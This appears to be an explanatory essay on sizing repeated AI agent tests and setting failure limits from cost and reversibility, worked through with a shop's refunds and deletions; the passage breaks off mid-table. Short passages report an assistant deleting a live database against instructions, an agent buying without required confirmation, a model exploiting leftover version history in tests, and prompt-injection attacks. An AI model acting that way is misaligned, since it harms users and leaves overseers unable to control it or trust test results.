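# How many times to run an AI agent test, and how reliable the agent must be for the task

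## What repeated runs of an agent test measure

An AI agent is a language model that software connects to tools, so that it can search a database, run a command, send a message or pay out a refund as well as answer questions. Companies and researchers test agents before trusting them with work, usually by giving them a set of tasks and counting how many they complete. The same agent may complete a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, even with the same model, instructions and tools. Because one attempt is weak evidence of reliability, evaluators repeat the test. How many times they need to repeat it depends on how reliable the agent has to be, which depends on how serious its failures would be.

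Suppose an online shop wants an AI agent to handle its customer service. The agent can answer questions about orders, issue refunds and delete customer accounts on request. A wrong answer annoys a customer, but a wrong refund costs money that the shop may not get back, and a wrongly deleted account may be impossible to restore.

### The parts of an agent test

A task is one defined piece of work, with a starting state and a rule for judging success. In one of the shop's tasks, a customer who ordered two lamps might want her money back for the broken one. The starting state is a copy of the shop's database with that order in it. The rule is that the database must end up with one refund, for one lamp, and no other change. The agent reads and changes the database through its tools. The environment is everything the agent acts on, plus the machines that run the test. The customer is usually a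 second language model with a script. A grader, which can be a program, a model or a person, applies the rule. A run is one complete attempt by the agent at one task, which many papers call a "trial" or "sample".

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The guide also notes that any such test measures the model together with its harness, the software that feeds the model its inputs and carries out its tool calls. Changing the harness therefore creates a different agent, which the old runs no longer describe.

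### Why identical runs differ

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely tokens. The model computes each new token from the text so far, so one different word near the start can change the rest of the run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software-repair tasks and compared the runs token by token. For one model at temperature 1, the median pair of runs first differed at the fifth token. The share of tasks solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which of the ten runs was used.

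Runs of the same test can differ even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely token. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two such runs of the open model Qwen3-32B on a repair to the web framework Django. The runs were identical for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one began a sentence about searching for a particular class and the other began a sentence about checking the source code. In the first run, the agent then searched a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

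The difference comes from rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. Graphics processors change that order depending on the type of chip, the number of chips and the number of requests they process together. This usually has no effect on the output, but it can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show a case in which a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one answer, but gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64% in another answer to the same question. They ran small open models at temperature zero on twelve hardware set-ups. With the common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points on a short set of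 competition problems. That was the extreme case, and the same model varied by about 1 point on a set of 500 mathematics problems. With 32-bit numbers, the variation almost disappeared.

Rounding alone cannot fully explain why the same request, sent twice to the same service, can get different answers, because the evaluator has not changed any hardware. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows this with a small experiment in which the same multiplication on the same chip gives identical results every time. The post concludes that results vary with the server's load, because the server groups incoming requests into batches whose size depends on how many other people are using the model at that moment (quoted in Willison, 2025). Engineers can write the computation so that batch size does not affect the result, but the version in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic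 Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) runs 34% slower on average.

Even removing both the random draw and the batch effect does not make an agent consistent. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, removed both and gave agents everyday jobs on a desktop computer. One agent, built on a Qwen model, succeeded in 29% of single runs, but succeeded in all three runs on only 17% of tasks. It did worse than it had with random draws, while two other agents did somewhat better without them. Making the model deterministic removes one source of variation but leaves any variation from outside the model, and it does not ensure that the agent follows a good path.

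A good deal of the variation between runs comes from outside the agent. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), the same Claude model with the same harness scored 6 percentage points higher on a set of command-line tasks when its machines had no resource cap than when they strictly enforced the specified limits. Under the strict limits, a momentary spike in memory use could end a run that would otherwise have succeeded. Anthropic's engineers also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, though they have not measured this. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested purely cosmetic changes to the desktop. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 61% of tasks in all three runs on an unchanged desktop, but 56% when two of the three runs used the altered one. The change made almost no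 difference for Kimi 2.5, another recent model. Vague instructions reduced reliability more. An agent can interpret an unclear request differently from run to run, while the grader accepts only one interpretation. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to spell out what counted as success, the share of tasks a GPT-5 agent completed in all three runs rose from 45% to 58%.

The simulated customer also affects how much test runs vary. When Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) tested customer-service agents in *τ-bench*, they set the agent's temperature to zero and the simulated customer's to one, so much of the variation between runs presumably came from the customer's wording. Real customers vary more. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 of the τ-bench tasks. The simulators were more alike and more cooperative than the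 people, giving more information at the start and pushing back less often when a conversation went wrong. The shop's test runs will therefore probably differ less from one another than its real conversations will. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that results were sensitive to which model played the user, even when the agent stayed the same. A simulated user can also break its own script. *UserProxyBench* (2026), which scores the user separately from the agent, reports that the most common failure of this kind hardly shows in the agent's score.

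Language models used as graders add their own noise. In a pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a judge model at temperature zero compared the same 50 pairs of answers ten times. It contradicted itself on 10 of the pairs, although the overall winner was the same every time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that one judge at temperature 1 agrees with itself 86% of the time, and that different judges agree with each other 76% of the time. The lower figure is more troubling, because averaging repeated verdicts from one judge will not remove that judge's consistent biases. Repeated runs will not correct faults in the grading rules either. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark whose grader, among other faults, rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after Anthropic fixed the faults and used a less restrictive harness.

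A program can check the shop's refunds and deletions by comparing the database with what it should contain, and Anthropic advises using such fixed checks wherever possible. A model or a person has to judge the tone of a reply.

### Success rate, pass@k and pass^k

An agent's success rate on a task is the long-run share of runs that succeed. A test can only estimate this rate: if eight of ten runs succeed, the estimate is 80%, but another ten runs might produce six or nine successes.

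Two further measures describe what happens over several runs. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k succeed. If the runs are independent and the agent succeeds with probability p each time, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

For an agent that succeeds 80% of the time:

| k | pass@k | pass^k |
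|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 51.2% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 32.8% |
| 10 | 99.99999% | 10.7% |

Both columns describe the same agent. A programmer who lets it try five times and needs only one version that passes the tests will almost always get one. If five customers bring it the same refund request, the chance that all five get the right refund is about one in three.

Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough, and pass^k for agents that users expect to work every time, mainly customer-facing ones. This seems right, but pass@k is only useful if there is a way to recognise the successful attempt. Unit tests do that for code. An account deletion takes effect on the first attempt, so nobody can choose among several attempts, and pass@k above k = 1 has no practical meaning for the shop.

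Pass^k also magnifies grading errors. If the agent is perfect but the grader wrongly rejects 2% of good runs, pass^8 is 0.98^8, or about 85%, and the shop would blame the agent for the missing 15 points. This is one reason to follow Anthropic's advice to read the transcripts of failed runs before believing a score. Anthropic also advises starting every run from a clean environment, because leftover files can make several runs fail together or help the agent unfairly. Its engineers had seen Claude gain an advantage on some tasks by reading the version history left by earlier runs. When runs influence one another, the formulas above no longer hold.

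### The origin of pass^k

Pass@k comes from research on code generation. Yao and colleagues, at the company Sierra, proposed pass^k in 2024 to test whether an agent would treat the same request the same way every time. Their benchmark has 115 tasks from an online shop and 50 from an airline. In each task, the agent receives a written policy and a set of tools, and talks with a customer played by GPT-4. A script hidden from the agent sets who the customer is and what she wants, and allows only one correct result under the policy. At the end, a program compares the database with that result and checks that the agent's messages contain any facts the customer needed. Two runs of a task can therefore both succeed even if the conversations differ.

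Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the check can be too lenient, since an agent might process a return without first asking the customer to confirm, which breaks the policy but leaves the database correct. The check could also fail an agent unfairly. Of 40 failed retail runs that the researchers examined by hand, 4 failed because of a mistake or ambiguity in the customer's script, which they then corrected.

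The best agent tested, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, succeeded in about 61% of runs on the retail tasks and 35% on the airline tasks. Its pass^8 on retail was below 25%. Several generations of models have since replaced the ones tested, so these figures don't show what an agent can do in late 2026.

They do still show how to read pass^k. If GPT-4o had succeeded on every retail task with the same probability of 61%, its pass^8 would have been 0.61^8, or about 2%. The actual figure was more than ten times that, because GPT-4o got some tasks right nearly every time and others hardly ever. For a whole set of tasks, pass^k is the average of the separate tasks' values, and one cannot get it by raising the overall success rate to the power k. (Yao and colleagues supply a formula that estimates it from the runs on each task.)

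The gap between the two measures persists in newer models. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues report that a strong GPT-5 agent completed about 78% of desktop tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten. On about 42% of tasks, then, the same agent succeeded in some runs and failed in others. A single run of each of these tasks would have shown only a success or a failure.

### How much ten runs can rule out

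Suppose the shop runs its lamp refund test ten times and the agent succeeds eight times. The obvious estimate of its success rate is 80%, but an agent with a true rate of 60% or 90% would also sometimes succeed eight times in ten. A confidence bound expresses this uncertainty as the highest or lowest true rate consistent with the results at a stated confidence level, usually 95%.

The lower bound is about 44%, the success rate at which an agent would have only a 2.5% chance of eight or more successes in ten runs. The upper bound is about 97%, the rate at which eight or fewer successes would be equally unlikely. The two chances add up to 5%, which leaves 95% confidence for the range between the bounds. The shop's eight successes in ten fit any true success rate in that range.

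If the shop is only worried that the agent may be worse than it looks, it can put the whole 5% chance of error on that side, which raises the lower bound to about 49%. More runs help much more. With 80 successes in 100 runs, the two-sided range shrinks to roughly 71% to 87%. With only one run, an agent with a 5% success rate will still succeed one time in twenty.

These bounds account only for chance variation between runs. Anthropic notes that the usual intervals for coding benchmarks already span 1 to 2 percentage points, and that differences in hardware add further variation. A cooperative simulated customer or a faulty grader shifts the results of all the runs together, which the calculation cannot detect.

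### Three questions and their different numbers of runs

The shop might want to know whether its agent deletes the wrong account less often than once in a thousand requests, what share of all requests the agent handles correctly, or whether a new version of the agent is better than the old one. The number of runs needed to answer one of these questions can be far too small for another, but people tend to answer all three from the same small table of results.

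The question about account deletions concerns a failure limit, the highest failure rate the shop will accept for that kind of action. Such a limit is low, so an acceptable agent and one that is somewhat too dangerous will both succeed on nearly every run. The lower the limit, the more runs it takes to tell them apart. Even an agent that fails one time in ten has a 35% chance of getting through ten runs without a failure.

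To measure an average success rate, the shop can choose how precise the figure must be, say to within five points. Since agents do well on some tasks and badly on others, it will need many different tasks more than many runs of a few. For a comparison, the number of tasks needed depends mainly on the size of the difference. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, because changes early in development tend to have large and visible effects. It adds that more mature agents may need larger and harder tests, because the improvements have become smaller. That is sensible advice for a team improving its product, but the shop would learn little from fifty such tasks about an event that happens once in a thousand requests.

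Anthropic recommends several runs per task but specifies neither how many nor a failure limit. One number would hardly suit everybody, because the number of runs needed depends on the limit. Suppose the shop instead starts with the number and chooses 20 deletion runs because that is what the budget allows. Even if all 20 succeed, a true failure rate of almost 14% remains possible at 95% confidence. The shop could have calculated before the first run that 20 runs were too few to show that the agent fails less than once in a thousand.

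If nobody has written down a limit on the failure rate before the 20 runs and one of them fails, people may also be tempted to accept 5%, even though losing an account would harm the customer just as much as before.

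## Setting the failure limit from stakes and reversibility

The shop can set its failure limits before it runs any tests, because they depend on what a mistake would cost, not on how good the agent is. It first lists the kinds of action the agent can take. For each kind, it records how the action can go wrong, what each failure would cost, how likely somebody is to notice and undo it in time, and how many times a year the agent will take that action.

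"Customer service" is too broad for a single failure limit, because its failures range from a clumsy apology to a mistakenly deleted account. Suppose the managers divide the work into three kinds of action. The agent drafts replies to customers' questions, and an employee approves each draft before it goes out. The agent issues refunds without approval. It permanently deletes customer records when a customer requests it.

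Listing the failures takes more imagination. A refund can be too large, go to the wrong customer, go out twice or never go out at all. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how agents fail, gives examples a shop might not think of, such as an agent that deletes active files because they match the word "old", or one that gets stuck in a loop and makes 10,000 unintended calls to a service.

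A single mistake can therefore reach many customers. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) adapt a formula that banks use to estimate loan losses. It multiplies the probability that a borrower defaults by the share of the loan the bank would then lose and by the amount outstanding. For an agent, they multiply the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by its "blast radius", or how far the harm spreads. The shop should estimate its losses the same way, counting every customer one mistake would affect.

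### The break-even limit

Suppose each action saves the shop an amount G, mostly in staff time, and each failure costs it L on average. If the agent fails on a share p of its actions, the shop gains G − pL per action. That falls to zero when

p = G/L.

This is the break-even limit, and an agent that fails more often loses the shop money. (If the shop saves G only when the action succeeds, the limit is G/(G + L). That is 16.7% instead of 20% for the drafts below, and makes almost no difference where losses are large.)

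The loss depends on whether the shop can undo the mistake. If r is the chance of a timely reversal, then

L = r × repair cost + (1 − r) × permanent loss.

Suppose an employee at the shop notices and reverses 95% of wrong refunds, which takes $20 of staff time each. The other 5% cost $420 each, because the shop spends the same $20 and never recovers the $400 payment. The average loss per wrong refund is 0.95 × $20 + 0.05 × $420 = $40. Suppose also that the agent saves $2 on each refund it handles. The failure limit is then 2/40, or 5%.

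A draft reply saves only $1, because an employee still has to read it. Suppose the employee catches 90% of bad drafts and spends $3 rewriting each one, and that each bad draft the employee misses costs $23 in apologies and lost business. The average loss per bad draft is 0.9 × $3 + 0.1 × $23 = $5, so the failure limit is $1 / $5 = 20%.

Nobody can reverse a permanent deletion, so r is zero. A wrong deletion costs $20,000 in compensation, legal work and lost business, against a saving of $2. The failure limit is therefore 0.01%, or one in 10,000 deletions.

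| Kind of action | Gain per action | Loss per failure | Failure limit | Actions a year | Failures a year at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft replies, approved by a person | $1 | $5 | 20% | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| Refunds | $2 | $40 | 5% | 5,000 | 250 |
| Permanent deletions | $2 | $20,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 | 0.1 |

Refunds and deletions save the same amount, yet the limit for deletions is 500 times stricter.

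The chance of reversal, r, needs more care than the other figures. More than half of the $40 loss on a wrong refund comes from the one case in twenty that nobody reverses. If the shop reversed only 80% of wrong refunds, the average loss would rise to $100 and the limit would fall to 2%. If it reversed 99%, the limit would be about 8%. Estimating r as the share of recorded refund errors that the shop put right will make it look too high, because the records leave out errors that nobody noticed.

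### Why severe failures need their own limits

When an action can fail in several ways, L is an average over all of them, so it can hide a rare disaster. Suppose an agent stuck in a loop pays out $30,000 in refunds before anybody stops it. That one failure cancels the savings from 15,000 refunds, which is three years' work. This kind of failure needs a separate limit from ordinary mistakes, such as refunding two lamps instead of one.

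In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) describe two imaginary agents that manage files. Both complete 80% of their tasks, but one fails by misnaming folders and misplacing files, while the other sometimes permanently deletes shared documents. The researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent could behave safely 99% of the time and do catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%, which an average would hide. They instead treat any decline in safety as a separate, hard constraint.

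Their own severity scale, though, gives a high-severity violation only four times the weight of a low-severity one. That may be good enough for comparing models, but a wrong deletion costs the shop 4,000 times as much as a bad draft.

The managers should also avoid pooling the three kinds of action. Together, the three save the shop $32,000 a year, which would pay for 1.6 wrong deletions a year if nothing else went wrong. That is a failure rate of 0.16%, sixteen times the limit. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, describe an established principle under which an organisation may accept one risk if it has achieved an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. They consider it unclear, for the most advanced AI systems, whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole system unacceptable. For the shop, it seems clear that it should,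 because the customers who get quicker replies are mostly not the ones whose records are wrongly deleted.

### From a rate per action to the risk over a year

Managers usually have to answer for a year's work, and a failure rate per action can look deceptively small. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one in n actions is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

An agent that fails on 0.5% of its actions has a 99.3% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 actions, and it fails five times on average.

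An agent exactly at the deletion limit of 0.01% has a 9.5% chance of deleting at least one wrong record in a year of 1,000 deletions, and a 63% chance over ten years. The managers might well find this too high, even though the agent breaks even. They can instead choose the risk R they would accept for the whole year. When R is small, the limit per action is roughly R/n, where n is the number of actions in the year. For a 1% chance of any wrong deletion in the year, the agent may fail on about 0.001% of deletions, which is ten times stricter than the break-even limit. If the business grows to 10,000 deletions a year, the limit has to be ten times stricter again, although each deletion is no more harmful.

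This calculation doesn't help with drafts and refunds, where some failures are practically certain, so the managers should look at the total cost instead. At the 5% limit, 250 wrong refunds cost $10,000 a year, exactly what the agent saves by handling refunds.

Failures that share a cause come in bursts. A faulty update could make the agent delete ten wrong records in one afternoon, as many as the limit allows in a century. For the same average rate, bursts make a year with any failures less likely than the formula implies, but make the bad years far worse. Nagaraj and Lee show that spreading the work over more agents does not remove this risk if they all run on the same model, since one fault can affect them all.

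### What the break-even limit leaves out

The break-even calculation assumes that the shop survives its losses. Saving $2 per deletion on 1,000 deletions a year, the shop needs ten years to save the $20,000 that one wrong deletion costs. A shop with $15,000 in the bank may not survive if the mistake comes in the second year. Ziosi and colleagues mention an established technique called risk-bearing capacity, which starts from how much an organisation can lose without endangering its stability or long-term goals. A shop that could not survive one wrong deletion should set the limit from the yearly risk of ruin and ignore the savings per deletion.

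The shop should count everyone's losses when it sets the limit, because it collects the savings while much of the damage from a lost record falls on the customer. Suppose only $2,000 of the $20,000 is the shop's own loss. If the managers count just that part, the limit rises from 0.01% to 0.1%, and customers bear ten times the risk without having agreed to it. Courts may also hold the shop responsible for customers' losses. Rabanser and colleagues recount the case of an Air Canada customer who bought a full-fare ticket to a family funeral after the airline's chatbot wrongly told him he could claim a discount afterwards. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay damages.

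The figures are also uncertain. If a wrong deletion might cost from $5,000 to $80,000, the limit might be anywhere from 0.04% down to 0.0025%. An agent that fails once in 10,000 deletions would meet the first limit but not the second. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that cost-benefit analysis is a poor fit where safety is critical and uncertainty is high, partly because some harms have no sensible price. I don't think that justifies skipping the calculation for a small shop, since managers who refuse to estimate a loss will still choose a limit, just with less thought. But it is a good reason to use the high end of the range for L.

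The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Ziosi and colleagues also discuss, requires developers to leave a safety margin below their risk thresholds in case the system later changes, the assessment has weaknesses or safeguards fail. Break-even is likewise best treated as the highest failure limit the shop could defend.

### Risk tiers, human error and marginal risk

A simpler method is to sort uses into fixed tiers. Syed and colleagues propose four: Critical for irreversible harm, High for significant but recoverable harm, Moderate for limited consequences, and Low for work that is easy to verify. The shop's drafts belong in Low, which explicitly includes drafting that a person reviews. Refunds fit High, alongside other work on financial accounts. Permanent deletion meets the definition of Critical even at a lamp shop, although the examples given for that tier are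 healthcare, critical infrastructure and legal systems. This is a good reason to assign tiers to actions rather than industries.

Tiers are quick to assign and need no dollar figure for a lost record. Arguing a permanent deletion out of the Critical tier is also harder than lowering a loss estimate from $20,000 to $10,000. But the tiers have no failure rates attached, so the shop can't use them to decide whether one wrong deletion in 1,000 is acceptable. They are more useful for deciding which actions need the full calculation. Syed and colleagues judge the severity of a failure by the scope of the harm, whether it is reversible, how autonomously the agent was acting, and whether anyone could detect the problem beforehand. These four criteria make a good checklist for estimating L and r.

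Many people would rather ask whether the agent makes fewer mistakes than the employee it replaces. This compares the agent with a real alternative, and people are often less reliable than one might expect. Guidance from HSE, Britain's Health and Safety Executive, assumes that an operator in a well-designed industrial plant fails to take the correct action about 10% of the time when the safety system requires it. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, a plant may be able to claim 1%. These figures describe people responding to alarms at hazardous sites, so the shop cannot apply them to its refund clerks. It would have to check a sample of its own past refunds.

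The human error rate also changes the break-even calculation, which so far has treated employees as if they never made mistakes. If employees fail at a rate q, the agent saves the shop their mistakes as well as their time, and break-even becomes

p = q + G/L.

If clerks get 3% of refunds wrong, the limit would be 8% instead of 5%. The shop would still break even because it spends less on wages, but customers would face nearly three times as many errors as before. Leaving q out gives a stricter limit. A shop that wants no customer to be worse off can require p to be no higher than q.

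Matching employees is not always enough, either. If they delete the wrong record once in 5,000 requests, an agent that does equally well fails at 0.02%, twice the deletion limit. The comparison then mainly shows that the shop's existing procedure is too risky.

Marginal risk, a more general version of the same idea, is the extra risk compared with a chosen baseline, such as a person, an older model or a competitor's product. A similar rule in European transport regulation, known by its French initials GAMAB, requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing ones. Ziosi and colleagues warn that AI developers use many different baselines, and that a moving baseline can produce a "boiling frog" effect in which the total risk climbs without anyone noticing. For example, if the shop starts with an agent that gets 2% of refunds wrong and accepts any new version whose failure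 rate is at most 1.1 times the last one's, ten small increases could bring the rate to 5.2%, which is over the agent's limit. A fixed limit prevents this, so the shop should use marginal risk only as an additional check.

### Absolute limits from safety engineering

In some industries, regulators set the limit. Ziosi and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below one in a million is "broadly acceptable". Between these figures, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

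This last idea also applies to the shop. Suppose its agent gets 4% of refunds wrong, which is within the limit, and a $500 software check would halve that rate. At 5,000 refunds a year, the check would prevent 100 errors and save $4,000. The shop should buy the check even though the agent has already passed.

The numbers themselves carry over less well. Writers on AI agents often quote the safety integrity levels (SILs) of IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems. Its bands, as reproduced in Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026), are as follows:

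| Level | Rare demands: chance of failure per demand | Frequent or continuous demands: dangerous failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 1 to 10 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 0.1 to 1 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 0.001 to 0.01 |

Rabanser and colleagues write that SIL 4 requires a probability of dangerous failure below 0.001%. That figure is the lower end of the standard's SIL 4 range for systems that are rarely called on. Such a system qualifies if it fails on fewer than 0.01% of demands, so their limit is ten times too strict. More importantly, they leave out the unit, which for this range is failures per demand.

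A demand is an occasion on which the safety system has to act. The per-demand column applies only if this happens no more than once a year, as with a household smoke alarm. The shop's agent deletes 1,000 records a year, so that column does not apply to it. Its limit of 0.01% per deletion amounts to about 11 failures per million hours, which is not good enough even for SIL 1, although 0.01% in the per-demand column would be SIL 3, the standard for an emergency shutdown system. The agent's rate is close to ten per million hours, the best rate HSE allows companies to claim for ordinary control equipment that is not part of a safety system.

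A safety system of this kind also differs from the shop's agent because it responds when something else has already gone wrong, so its failure alone does not cause an accident. *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, from the equipment maker Omron, explains that engineers find the required level from the accident rate they can tolerate and the rate of demands. If a plant needs its emergency valve once in ten years and can tolerate one accident in 2,000 years, the valve may fail on one demand in 200, or 0.5%, which falls within SIL 2. At the shop, the agent's wrong deletion is itself the accident. The shop should therefore not copy the engineers' percentages, but it can use their method of calculating backward from a yearly risk.

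### Autonomy and the demand for 99.9% or more

Rabanser and colleagues recommend requiring higher reliability from agents that act more autonomously. A bad code suggestion is only annoying if a programmer reviews it before using it, but the output of an agent that answers customers or runs a database unattended takes effect immediately. They conclude that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable working on its own.

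The break-even formula supports this, because a reviewer raises the chance that somebody catches a mistake in time. If the shop sent its drafts without review, each bad one would cost the full $23. The agent would also save more, since no one would have to read the drafts, but even if the saving doubled to $2, the limit would still fall from 20% to under 9%.

A reviewer who approves drafts without reading them carefully has much the same effect. Syed and colleagues list approval fatigue and excessive trust in the machine as typical problems when people supervise agents. If the shop's employee caught only half of the bad drafts, the average loss would be $13 and the failure limit would drop to about 8%, even though the employee still had to approve every draft.

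In *New Paper*, a blog post about the research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan believe an agent doing high-stakes autonomous work needs an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before its reliability stops being a concern. They are answering the objection that an accurate enough agent need not fail predictably, so the range is their estimate of the accuracy at which even completely unpredictable errors become tolerable. It is not a minimum for all unattended agents, and they offer it as a judgement, without a calculation.

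For the shop's permanent deletions, the range seems about right, since a failure limit of 0.01% means succeeding 99.99% of the time. The agent also issues refunds unattended, but 95% is enough to break even on those because the shop can recover most of the money. Requiring 99.9% for refunds would keep a profitable agent out of use to prevent errors that cost $40 each. Even 99.999% may be too lenient if one failure could ruin the business, because an agent that takes a million actions a year would still fail ten times. The range also runs from one failure in 1,000 actions to one in 100,000, so anyone who adopts it still has to choose a target within it.

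The required percentage also depends on whether it counts single actions or whole tasks. Suppose a task takes 20 actions and any error spoils the result. An agent that gets each action right 99.9% of the time completes the task correctly only 98% of the time. To reach 99.9% for the task, it would need about 99.995% for each action.

Agents may also be unable to meet very strict limits for some time. Rabanser and colleagues expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%, and doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach the reliability they call for. They admit that this is a guess, and that extending the recent trend in a straight line would bring agents to perfect reliability in about three years. If their guess is right, a shop with a limit of 0.01% can't rely on waiting for a better model and will have to make its deletions safer in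 some other way.

### When to block an action or require approval

Safety engineers prefer removing a danger to guarding against it, and prefer a guard to a warning. Ziosi and colleagues explain that a safe design is likely to keep working, while guards can fail and people may ignore instructions. For the shop, the safest design is an agent with no tool for permanent deletion. A guard would be software that holds each deletion until an employee approves it. The weakest option is a line in the agent's instructions forbidding it to delete anything without permission.

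Rabanser and colleagues cite two incidents that show why instructions are not enough. An AI assistant from the coding company Replit deleted a live database although its instructions forbade it. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, made a purchase without the required confirmation from the user. The shop should therefore enforce approval in software that the agent cannot change or bypass.

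In Nagaraj and Lee's mathematical model, only prevention works against irreversible harm, because no amount of detection or reversal can make such harm acceptable. The proof assumes that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. This is true of an alarm that goes off after a record has been deleted, but not of an approval step that holds the deletion until somebody agrees, so the result does not follow when there is such a step. The work is preliminary and its numbers are illustrative, but the practical lesson is sound: monitoring after a permanent deletion does not help the customer whose record was deleted.

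A good test score should not be enough to let an agent take an action if a single failure would be ruinous. Testing can make such a failure unlikely, but it doesn't reduce the damage if one happens. A good score is also not enough when the failure limit is too strict for the company to verify. Showing that an agent fails on fewer than 0.01% of deletions takes about 30,000 runs without a failure, and few small companies will run that many.

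It also applies when somebody might cause the failure on purpose. Agents read emails and web pages, and an attacker can hide instructions in them (prompt injection). Syed and colleagues describe tests by Zhan and colleagues in which such attacks succeeded about one time in four against an agent built on GPT-4. That model is several generations old, and newer ones may resist better. But an attacker looks for a message that works and sends it as often as necessary, so a failure rate measured with ordinary customers can't be used to predict what an attacker can achieve.

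Whether to block the action or ask for approval depends on what the reviewer can see and how many requests there are. An employee can catch a mix-up by comparing the account number in the customer's own email with the one in the deletion request, but probably not by reading only the agent's summary, "customer requests deletion of account 4471", because the summary will contain the same mistake. If no independent check is possible, the agent should not be able to take the action. The shop's 1,000 deletions a year come to about four per working day, which one person can check properly. With several hundred a day, the reviewer would soon start approving requests without checking them.

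Even with careful human approval, the agent must be reliable. Suppose it picks the wrong record in 1% of requests. If the reviewer misses 10% of these errors, which is HSE's typical figure for plant operators, the shop will delete the wrong record in 0.1% of cases, ten times its limit. To meet the 0.01% limit, the reviewer could miss no more than 1% of the errors, which is HSE's best case. With a typical reviewer, the agent can pick the wrong record in at most 0.1% of requests. These figures assume that the reviewer is equally likely to catch every mistake. In practice, the agent and the reviewer will probably both confuse customers with similar names.

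Making the action reversible often helps more than better testing or closer review. The shop could have the agent mark a record for deletion, hide it from staff and erase it only after 30 days. If customers or employees notice 99% of wrong deletions within that time, and restoring a record costs $20, the average loss per wrong deletion falls from $20,000 to 0.99 × $20 + 0.01 × $20,000, or about $220. The break-even limit rises roughly 90-fold, from 0.01% to about 0.9%, without any improvement in the agent. The drawback is that a customer who wants her data gone has to wait a month, and the shop has to keep it secure in the meantime.

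## Turning the failure limit into a consistency threshold

The shop's failure limits (20% for drafts, 5% for refunds and 0.01% for deletions) cover everything the agent will do in a year, but a test covers only a few runs of each task on a list. The shop therefore has to restate each limit as a pass mark on those runs, called a consistency threshold.

The simplest pass mark is an average success rate. Rabanser and colleagues suggest criteria such as "succeeds on at least 95% of runs", which would match the 5% failure limit for refunds. Whether an average is enough depends on whether failures are concentrated in a few tasks or spread across all of them.

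### What an average hides

Suppose two agents each handle ten kinds of refund, and both succeed in 90% of runs. Agent A always fails on gift card refunds and never fails on the other nine kinds. Agent B fails in 10% of runs on every kind.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| pass^8 | 90% | 43% |
| pass@8 | 90% | almost 100% |
| Success on the worst task | 0% | 90% |

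Agent A is easier to use unattended, because the shop can send gift-card refunds to an employee and the agent will get the rest right. No such rule would help with Agent B, because nobody can tell in advance which refund it will get wrong. Rabanser and colleagues prefer agents like A because failures on a fixed set of tasks allow targeted repairs and safeguards. Agent B is better for drafts, where an employee can reject a bad reply and ask for another. It would produce at least one good draft in two attempts 99% of the time, while Agent A would fail on gift-card refunds however often it tried.

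Agent A's advantage depends on the shop having tested gift-card refunds. If the shop left them out of the test, Agent A would score 100% and then fail every customer who asked for one.

Real agents differ in this way too. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, present Thinkingbox, a set of 507 business tasks in retail, travel, car insurance and staff support. They ran each agent 20 times on every task, with a simulated customer who revealed some facts only when asked. A program then checked the database for wrong, missing or extra changes.

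| Model | Average success (pass@1) | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
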